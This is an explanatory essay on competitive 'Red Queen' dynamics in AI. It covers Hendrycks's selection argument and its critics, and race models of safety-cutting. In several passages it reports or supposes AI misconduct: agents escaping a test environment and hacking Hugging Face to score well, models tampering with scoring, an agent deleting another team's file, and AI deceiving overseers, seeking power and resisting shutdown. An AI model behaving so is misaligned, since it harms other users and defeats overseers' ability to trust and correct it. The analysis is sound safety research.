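# The Red Queen race in AI development: selection pressure, racing and the case against pausing alone

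## What is a Red Queen race, and how well does the picture fit AI?

A Red Queen race is a competition in which each party's effort cancels its rivals' effort, so all must keep working to hold their relative position. The name comes from a children's book by way of evolutionary biology, where it has been used since 1973 for an explanation of why species die out. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply the same idea, sometimes under other names, to the competition among companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to that between the United States and China. They use it to support quite different claims about which AI systems will spread, how careful their makers will be, and whether any competitor can stop without losing too much.

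### Carroll's race and Van Valen's fossils

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Alice runs fast alongside the Red Queen, a living chess piece, but when they stop, she is still under the tree where they began. Alice says that at home, so much running would have got them somewhere. The Queen replies that in her country "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place", and that anyone who wants to get somewhere else must run at least twice as fast.

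Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, borrowed the line for his 1973 paper "A New Evolutionary Law". He gathered the geological lifespans of about 25,000 taxonomic groups (Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*) and plotted how many members of each larger group survived to each age. On a logarithmic scale the points fell close to a straight line, which means a constant rate of loss. If there are N₀ genera at the start and they disappear at a constant rate r, then N(t) = N₀ · exp(−rt) remain after time t, and half of any set of survivors will vanish in the next (ln 2)/r years, however old they are. The rate differs between groups such as mammals and molluscs, but within a group, a genus that has lasted twenty million years is as likely to go extinct in the next million as one that has just appeared.

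This is odd if natural selection improves species, since an old lineage has had longer to adapt. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which also evolve. If a prey animal becomes faster, its predator then needs sharper sight, and the prey is soon no safer than before. He thought each species was "to a good approximation" in a zero-sum game against others, where one side's gain is another's loss (the passage is reproduced in OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen*). Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) write in *Running with the Red Queen* that species must keep evolving to survive, "yet on average their fitness remains unchanged", where fitness means roughly success in surviving and reproducing.

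The Red Queen hypothesis has remained more popular than the law of constant extinction it was meant to explain. Palaeontologists soon questioned whether extinction rates are constant, though the pattern seems to hold for some groups with good fossil records. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) disputes the explanation itself, calling three of its assumptions demonstrably false: that adaptation is continuous, that organisms are important agents of extinction, and that living things divide up an unchanging quantity of resources. In the paper's model of three interacting species, all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes. Applying the Red Queen to AI therefore means borrowing from a contested hypothesis.

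### Relative and absolute position

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $12 billion a year, and each firm's market share equals its share of their combined development spending. If each spends $1 billion, each gets half the market, and if both double their spending, each still gets half. The extra spending leaves their relative position unchanged, but it may greatly improve their absolute position, meaning what their products can do.

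The yearly profit of one firm, in billions of dollars, depends on both firms' choices:

| | Rival spends 1 | Rival spends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm spends 1** | 5 | 3 |
| **Firm spends 2** | 6 | 4 |

The firm earns a billion more by doubling, whatever its rival does. If both double, they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own choice. But each then earns 4 billion, instead of the 5 billion it would have earned if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

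*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a theoretical paper on financial markets, proves a general version for N traders who compete in computing power. Trader i chooses an effort γᵢ, and the payoff is

Uᵢ = R(γᵢ − γ̄) − c(γᵢ) − δ(γ̄)Sᵢ.

R is the reward for running faster than the average γ̄, c is the cost of running, and the last term is the value that everyone's existing trading signals lose as the whole field speeds up. In the symmetric equilibrium all choose the same effort γ*, which satisfies

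R′(0)(1 − 1/N) − δ′(γ*)S/N = c′(γ*).

Each of the N traders weighs the full private gain from getting ahead against only 1/N of the damage its effort does to the field. With many traders, the damage hardly affects the decision. They all end up worse off, and none has moved ahead of the others. A planner who cared about the total would set the effort to zero unless it also created something of value to society, an exception that matters a good deal for AI.

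### How the picture passed to AI

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the idea to AI developers most carefully, in a theorem named "The Red Queen Effect" with a quotation from Carroll beneath it. In its model, a firm's price and market share depend on its capability relative to the global frontier. If the firm stops investing while the frontier grows at rate g, its relative capability decays at rate g, even though its systems are as good as before. To hold its value, it must invest at least (δ₀ + δ₁g)/M of its revenue, where δ₀ is ordinary depreciation, δ₁ is the pressure from the frontier and M is a research multiplier. The bound takes g as given, but the developers themselves produce most of g, so if they all slowed down, each could invest less and still keep its place.

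The phrase is often used more loosely. The newsletter Ninzaverse applies it to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and concludes that none of them can pause, but offers more assertion than evidence. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) is instead about competition among AI-written programs. Its algorithm has language models write "warriors" for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another, over many rounds of evolution. It is not clear that Dan Hendrycks, who has argued at greatest length that natural selection will act on AI systems, uses the phrase. When *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes remedies for competition, it refers to "race dynamics" and cutting corners.

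The Red Queen picture supports three claims. The selection claim, whose main proponent is Hendrycks, is that competition among developers and users will spread AI systems with traits harmful to people. The safety-cutting claim is that developers in a race will each spend less on safety than they would without one. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this claim into a mathematical model. The ceding claim is that a developer or country that pauses unilaterally gives its place to less careful rivals and makes no one safer. A unilateral pause is a halt or marked slowdown by one developer or country without a matching commitment from its rivals.

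None of the three claims follows from the table of profits above, which shows only that both firms will spend and neither will get ahead. Each claim needs a different extra premise. The selection claim requires that the traits that win customers also hurt people. The safety-cutting claim requires that taking care uses money or time a firm could have spent on competing. The ceding claim depends on what the remaining rivals are like and how they behave once one firm has dropped out.

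Each of these claims can be true without the others. Even if every developer funded safety in full, users might still choose the most addictive products, and selection would then do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives recommendation algorithms and addictive content as a case that healthy market competition failed to prevent. It describes safety-cutting as a separate process, in which one company trims its safety spending to improve its position, the others match it, and all end up spending less than they would prefer while their relative positions stay about the same. That could happen before a single decisive launch, with no generations of AI systems for selection to work on. If it happens only because developers are close together, one that dropped out might relieve the pressure on the rest, which would count against the ceding claim. Conversely, ceding to a rival that is reckless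 by temperament is dangerous even if racing has no effect on anyone's safety budget.

### Progress, finish lines and agreements

Unlike Alice, who runs but stays under the same tree, AI developers make progress even when they gain no ground on each other. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how, in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 after Anthropic had seemed to lead. Both firms improved their coding tools, so their users gained even though the effort largely cancelled out between the firms. In the two-firm example, if the doubled spending had enlarged the market to $16 billion, each firm would have earned $6 billion, more than before the race began. *Financial Epiplexity* makes an exception for markets that grow in this way. Vermeij and Roopnarine also rejected the zero-sum assumption for living things, because cooperation among species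 can enlarge the pool of resources.

The dangers are also absolute. Second Thoughts described Anthropic's Mythos model as astonishingly capable at finding security flaws in software, and that matters to everyone who runs software, whichever company is ahead. A pure Red Queen race would do little more than waste money, because everyone would end up where they started. Carroll's scene is misleading here, because people fear the AI race for the more capable systems it produces.

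AI developers are also not all in the same race. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses evolutionary terms but describes laboratories dividing into niches: Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Cohere sells to businesses, and others compete on openness. A firm with its own niche can ignore much of the competition elsewhere. The Red Queen picture fits best at the frontier, among the few developers whose general-purpose models are close substitutes.

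Carroll's race has no finish, but many people expect the AI race to have one. *To regulate or not* (2019), a study of race models, describes competitors who want "to be the first to cross the finish line" and so take the lead in transformative AI. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". It is less clear where the finish line would be. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) lists several possible goals: artificial general intelligence, recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), talent, the best models and the top scores on tests.

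The difference changes how much a firm loses by pausing. Suppose the frontier doubles every year and a firm stops for one year. In the model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, the firm's relative capability halves, and it stays at half if the firm then resumes at the frontier's pace. To recover its place, the firm must run faster than everyone else, much as the Queen told Alice. That is a serious loss, but the firm is still in business and can try again. If the race ends with a decisive prize, a year's pause near the end could lose everything. The ceding claim is therefore far stronger if the race has a finish line, and people who invoke the Red Queen while talking of victory are combining two pictures with different consequences.

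Finally, AI developers can see a race coming and may manage to agree to call it off, which species cannot do. In July 2026, Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI: "we must coordinate to slow down the race." By September, according to Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

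Competitors can understand that they are in a race and still be unable to leave it. The prisoner's dilemma assumes players who understand their position perfectly well. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Much depends on what rivals can observe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that respond to one another's progress but see a rival's internal capabilities only after a delay, when it deploys them. Foresight also permits moves that evolution does not, such as sprinting to pre-empt a rival or making an agreement that serves the parties at the public's expense. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, suspects the American giants of seeking such an agreement. He thinks they would love to stop battling each other and to have protection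 from China, and that talk of danger may get them both.

### The Court Jester and the Red King

The Court Jester hypothesis, an alternative to the Red Queen that Anthony Barnosky named in 1999, holds that changes in the physical environment, such as climate shifts, movements of the Earth's crust and asteroid impacts, start the major changes in evolution. Barnosky allowed that both hypotheses could be true, with competition dominant over short periods and the environment over long ones.

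For AI, the jester would be whatever sets the pace from outside the contest, such as the supply of chips and electricity, the mood of investors or a government order. If these matter most, one developer's pause will hardly affect the overall speed, and a government that wants to slow AI should focus on chips and power before agreements among laboratories. The analogy is imperfect because competition among AI developers causes data centres to be built, whereas competition among mammals does not cause the climate. Axios called the construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to AI. A collapse of confidence would hit every developer at once, as an asteroid would, but the race would have helped to cause it.

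The Red King effect is a closer relative. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied mutualism, in which both species gain from an interaction, and found that the slower evolver is likely to take the larger share of the benefits. For example, ants protect certain caterpillars from parasites and receive a sugary food in return, and the two species in effect bargain over how much. A species that evolves quickly soon adjusts to a poor offer, while one that evolves slowly keeps its old terms until its partner adapts to them. Bergstrom and Lachmann wrote in a companion chapter that slow evolution ties a species' hands and so works as a commitment.

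Whether evolving faster or slower helps a population depends on the payoffs. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two populations can settle on either of two arrangements. One is worth 2 to the first population and 1 to the second, and the other is the reverse. If both hold out for their favourite, each gets 0. If both give way, each gets k, a number below 2. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, the slower population has the advantage when k is above 1, and the faster one when k is below 1. Veller and colleagues added finite populations and rare mutations and found a different long-run pattern. Weaker natural selection on a population helped it when k was small and hurt it when k was large, while its mutation rate and generation time made no difference.

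If the Red King effect applied to AI developers, a company that was slow to abandon its terms (no release without outside tests, for instance) might draw its rivals towards them, provided that all of them gained from having some common rule. The effect concerns how slowly a company changes its bargaining position, not how slowly it builds AI, so the 2003 result is no evidence that a laboratory which pauses will come out ahead. A personal essay of October 2025, *The Red Queen Runs, The Red King Waits*, expresses the hope that humanity can be the slow partner to a fast-evolving AI and anchor cooperation on its own terms. This assumes that humans and AI have a mutually beneficial relationship to bargain over. Bergstrom told the University of Washington, for *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002), that he did not expect natural selection to favour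 species that evolve slowly. Veller and colleagues found that where one side's success is the other's loss, faster evolution helps, however a population achieves it.

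## Does competition select for AI systems that harm people?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) predicts that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI systems that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown, even if nobody sets out to build such systems. This worries him more than the waste of arms races, on which he cites Van Valen.

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread itself or its traits at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. A cuckoo that leaves its eggs in another bird's nest similarly gains time to feed and lay more eggs, without any plan to cheat. The definition is wide enough to include an AI system that automates a task and leaves a worker without a job. By that standard, a steam drill that replaces workers might also be selfish. Even if selection favours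 selfish AI in this sense, Hendrycks needs further arguments to show that it favours AI that lies or seizes power.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes. For AI, fitness is the rate at which people copy, imitate or keep using a variant, compared with other variants.

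Hendrycks expects variation because different owners want different things from AI. Companies want profit, armies want defence, and individuals want assistants that suit them. He thinks a variety of competing systems is more likely than a single system leaping so far ahead overnight that it has no competitors. Retention is easy to satisfy because developers build new models by modifying old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse earlier designs, data and training environments. Fitness will differ because people will adopt some systems more than others. According to Hendrycks, web browsers already evolve this way. Chrome offered features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's successor, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome.

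It is hard to find a technology that doesn't meet these conditions. Hendrycks's own examples include car designs, musical genres and legal systems, which few people fear. He argues that AI systems are different because they are agents, which can act on the world in a way that a car design cannot. He adds that once the conditions hold, the only question is how intense the selection pressure will be, and he expects it to be high if AI systems change quickly, vary widely and face fierce competition. But the conditions also don't determine which traits selection will favour.

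### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes this clearer. Hendrycks appeals to it but argues in words. In its usual form it is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ).

Here zᵢ measures some trait of variant i, and wᵢ is the variant's fitness, taken here as the number of copies it leaves. Bars denote averages, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait over one generation. The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term accounts for changes in the trait between a variant and its copies.

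Suppose half of all AI agents cut corners, and people make 1.2 copies of each corner-cutter and 1.0 of each other agent. Let z be 1 for a corner-cutter and 0 for any other agent, so z̄ is the share of corner-cutters. Average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.0) = 0.05. If copies always behave like their originals, the last term is zero, and the share rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50% to 54.5%. After ten generations it is about 86%.

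If buyers or regulators punish corner-cutting enough to reverse the ratio, corner-cutting disappears under the same equation. Developers can also change the last term by retraining some of the copies to stop cutting corners.

| Share of corner-cutters after | 0 generations | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-cutters have the 1.2 to 1.0 advantage | 50% | 54.5% | 71.3% | 86.1% |
| Other agents have the advantage | 50% | 45.5% | 28.7% | 13.9% |
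| Corner-cutters have the advantage, but developers correct one in six of their copies | 50% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

These numbers are illustrative. The equation holds whichever row describes the real world, so it cannot show whether AI will become more dangerous. That depends on what people reward and on how much bad behaviour developers can find and correct.

### Why Hendrycks expects the harmful traits to win

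Hendrycks argues that competition favors deception because people reward an AI system for what they think is true or useful. A system that knows more than they do may be rewarded more for agreeing with their mistakes than for correcting them. He also argues that an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally outperform one with the rule "never break the law" because it has more options.

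To show how competition could favour self-preservation, he imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so embedded in a firm's daily operations that removing it would be costly. The firm is more likely to keep the second. The systems don't need to be cunning for this to happen, since firms also keep ageing office software because it is hard to remove. He thinks competition also favours power-seeking, because an agent with more resources and influence is better at achieving its user's goals. This argument is weaker, because users benefit when an agent acquires resources for them but lose when it takes control away from them, so they have a reason to distinguish between the two.

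Evolution has also produced altruism. Vampire bats, for instance, regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind such behaviour would protect people from AI, and thinks that most would not:

- Reciprocity works when the other party can return a favour or damage a reputation. AI systems far more capable than people would have little to gain from us, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens.
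- Kin selection favours helping relatives when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality incorrectly, but his argument does not depend on it.) AI systems would be far more closely related to one another than to us, so kin selection could turn them against people.
- Group selection favours cooperative groups over uncooperative ones, but groups made up only of AI systems might outcompete groups that included slower humans.
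- Moral reasoning would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. Hendrycks thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all three.

The argument about reciprocity applies to a future in which people have nothing left to offer. Today they own the computers and decide which models run on them, so they have a lot to bargain with. Hendrycks expects people to hand over that control gradually, because firms that delegate more to AI will outperform those that delegate less.

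Hendrycks proposes several layers of defence, because he thinks each has flaws. Developers could train AI systems to weigh several moral theories, as a parliament weighs the views of its parties. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception. AI systems could act together to stop any one of them from seizing power, though they might also collude against people. Governments could regulate AI as they do aviation. Tests alone are not enough, because an agent may behave well only while someone is watching. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests. Hendrycks ends by recommending safety research, a delay of several decades before anyone gives AI systems rights, and cooperation among companies and countries to remove the competitive pressure.

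In a shorter restatement later in 2023, he and his colleagues respond to the objection that developers can refuse to build selfish systems. They think developers have little choice. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019, when it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which also came to believe that it had to sell products. These cases show that competition changes companies, but not that it favours deceptive models, which the selection claim depends on.

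### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places evolving populations along several dimensions according to how closely they resemble a textbook case of natural selection. The dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy their traits, whether small changes in traits produce small changes in fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

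AI development is a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. Engineers often make large redesigns, whereas biological evolution mostly works through small variations. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, which tangles the lines of descent. Neither difference is very reassuring, because a harmful but profitable feature could spread faster if companies copy it from their rivals. The difference that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is that intelligent people direct the process, choosing which changes to try and which systems to keep.

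This makes animal breeding a better comparison than life in the wild. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, as Lewontin requires, yet the result is the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses the minimal definition to show that AI will evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, with no breeder in charge.

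Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply in an appendix. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection is unhelpful because competition also constrains the people doing the selecting, who will choose whatever keeps them competitive. Both sides have a point, since selection by people need not produce selfishness but doesn't guarantee safety either. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that some breeders want fighting dogs and that an army may want lethal AI.

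Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the costly settlements that followed the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early warnings that commercial pressure would erode standards. The aviation example is less reassuring for AI because a passenger who chooses a careless airline risks dying in a crash, whereas a company that buys a deceptive sales agent may profit while its customers are harmed. Regulation and liability can make the company pay for that harm, and Boudry and Friederich's optimism is conditional on such pressures. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

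An AI system that understands how people are selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without provoking an effective response from their designers, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from. It is less effective if a flaw in training produces some selfishness first, because selection would then only have to preserve it. Boudry and Friederich leave such cases aside, but they allow that deceptive AI could still be catastrophic.

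They do concede that AI systems would be dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Someone might also deliberately set up a Darwinian tournament, or release such systems by mistake. Like Hendrycks, they would expect the winners to seek dominance and resist shutdown if the contest lasted for many generations. They suggest that superintelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, but admit that this is speculative. Planning would not end competition among several such systems, just as it has not ended competition among the companies now racing to build them.

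### Selection for pleasing people

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, sides with Boudry and Friederich. Living things must constantly maintain themselves, and natural selection has given them drives to survive and to compete for resources. Heylighen argues that language models don't have to maintain themselves and that people select them for usefulness. He therefore expects them to become submissive and sycophantic, and sees no reason why they would want to dominate. He still thinks sycophantic models can do serious harm, since chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions and even suicides.

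Hendrycks also lists sycophancy among the traits that selection may favour, so he and his critics agree on more than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about whether anything worse will follow. Heylighen's argument gives some reason to doubt that AI will want power for its own sake, but a system can also cause damage while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers that would give them a high score on a cybersecurity test.

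El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested more directly whether rewarding models for winning people over makes them less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about the news. The model wrote two messages for each item, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities who chose between the two. El and Zou then trained the first model on the message that the majority preferred and discarded the other. This is close to one round of Lewontin's process, in which variants differ in success and the more successful one is kept. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts about both messages.

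GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content. El and Zou's abstract pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. The table pairs gains and harms from the same run, using the text-feedback results.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
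| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to remain truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. Some effects are small in absolute terms. For example, the 14% rise in sales misrepresentation cited in the abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches.

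The results do not show that dishonesty made the messages more persuasive. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, and Llama's social media posts became more successful while containing less disinformation. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but does not establish why.

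The simulated customers judged the pitches without seeing the original product descriptions, so when a model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone, they could not catch it. This resembles some markets, but not those with product reviews, refunds and lawsuits. The experiment supports a limited version of the selection claim, that dishonesty can increase without anyone asking for it if people reward persuasion and cannot check the facts. It provides little evidence about self-preservation or power-seeking.

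### Cheating rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 current commercial models cheat on ordinary tasks, which includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

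Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, InternetUA reports. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so two models from one developer can differ nearly as much as models from different developers.

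These figures are evidence that competition doesn't force every leading developer to release a model that cheats often. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing hard, and their models cheat least. That fits the domestication view, in which developers can remove a trait by selecting against it. But the rates could also be low because the models hide their cheating well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some instances.

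Gray Swan's results also don't show whether selection favors cheating, because they measure how often models cheat but not how cheating affects their use. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal shares of all use, making the average cheating rate 31.8%. If use of Astra then grew 1.2 times as fast as use of Flash, the average would fall to 29.0%. If Flash had that advantage instead, the average would rise to 34.6%. Gray Swan's results are compatible with both outcomes. To find out which is happening, researchers would need to track how much people use each model over several generations, and separate the effect of cheating from those of price, speed and ability.

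## Do developers in a race cut safety?

Even without selection among AI systems, a developer may skip safety work it knows how to do because a rival is close behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, and most later work starts from their model.

### Running to the precipice

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

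A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the less a team can make up for lack of skill by being careless. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only a tenth of the distance between the weakest possible team and the strongest.

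Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then face the same choice, and in the symmetric Nash equilibrium they all pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε:

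- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

Cutting stops paying when the two are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%. At full safety, each team wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team drops to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its payoff rises to 0.54. Its rival has the same reason to cut safety. Once both are at 0.5, a further drop to 0.4 would again raise a team's chance of winning to 59.5%, but its payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24, so neither goes further. This is exactly a Red Queen race, because each team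 still wins half the time, as it did at full safety, and both teams' payoffs have halved. The calculation doesn't include the public, which would also suffer the disaster.

With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose from carelessness, but cutting safety gives it as large an advantage as before. If there are two teams and enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. Nobody knows how to measure the enmity between OpenAI and Google to within a factor of two, so the model can't predict how dangerous their race is. But it shows that a race can lead teams to cut safety heavily even when they all fully understand the danger.

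### Is it safer to know where rivals stand?

*Racing to the Precipice* finds, most surprisingly, that more information about capabilities increases the danger. If each of n teams knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams. Strong teams are therefore careful and weak ones take more risk. If all capabilities are public, only the leader's advantage Δ over the second team matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team would have to drop to 0.25 to draw level, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because winning at that level is worth 0.25 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.5). If the lead is tiny, however, the leader takes almost no precautions.

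The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e and capability range μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% (1/3) | 41.7% (5/12) |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no information. But public information is riskier than private information only in the top row, so even in the model, giving teams more information doesn't always increase the risk.

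The top row is also suspect because, when capabilities are public, an arbitrarily small improvement in score can turn a certain loss into a certain win. A team can therefore gain a lot by taking a little extra risk. Real races have few such jumps, since nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still sell a great deal. Competitors may also prefer a careful rival's victory to a disaster they cause themselves. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a blog post written partly with Nuño Sempere, starts from that possibility.

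Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed the jump. In their version, two states with scores k₁ and k₂ compete, and the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of winning, and with m = 50 it gives 99.3%. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one. Public information can now lead the states to compete less, if it shows that they are far apart, or to cut safety sharply, if it shows that they are close. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and less dangerous below that. Complete ignorance was at least as safe as private information throughout.

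*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and decisiveness matters in its model in much the same way. If evenly matched countries differ only in that one races, at a safety level of 0.85, while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time when the model's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1, but only 54% of the time when it is 1. At that higher level of uncertainty, racing brings little benefit for the added risk.

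Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information might well have prevented that build-up. But the example is about how many missiles the Americans built and how fast, and it provides little evidence about whether they took less care with each one. The paper also has only one case for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap, which is too few to test the theory.

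They also bring the model closer to AI by making the loser's precautions count. In the 2013 version only the winner's precautions matter, whereas several companies now deploy powerful systems at once. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, then with full enmity and no information, equilibrium safety is half what it would otherwise be, because each state bears the whole burden of its own precautions but gets only half the benefit.

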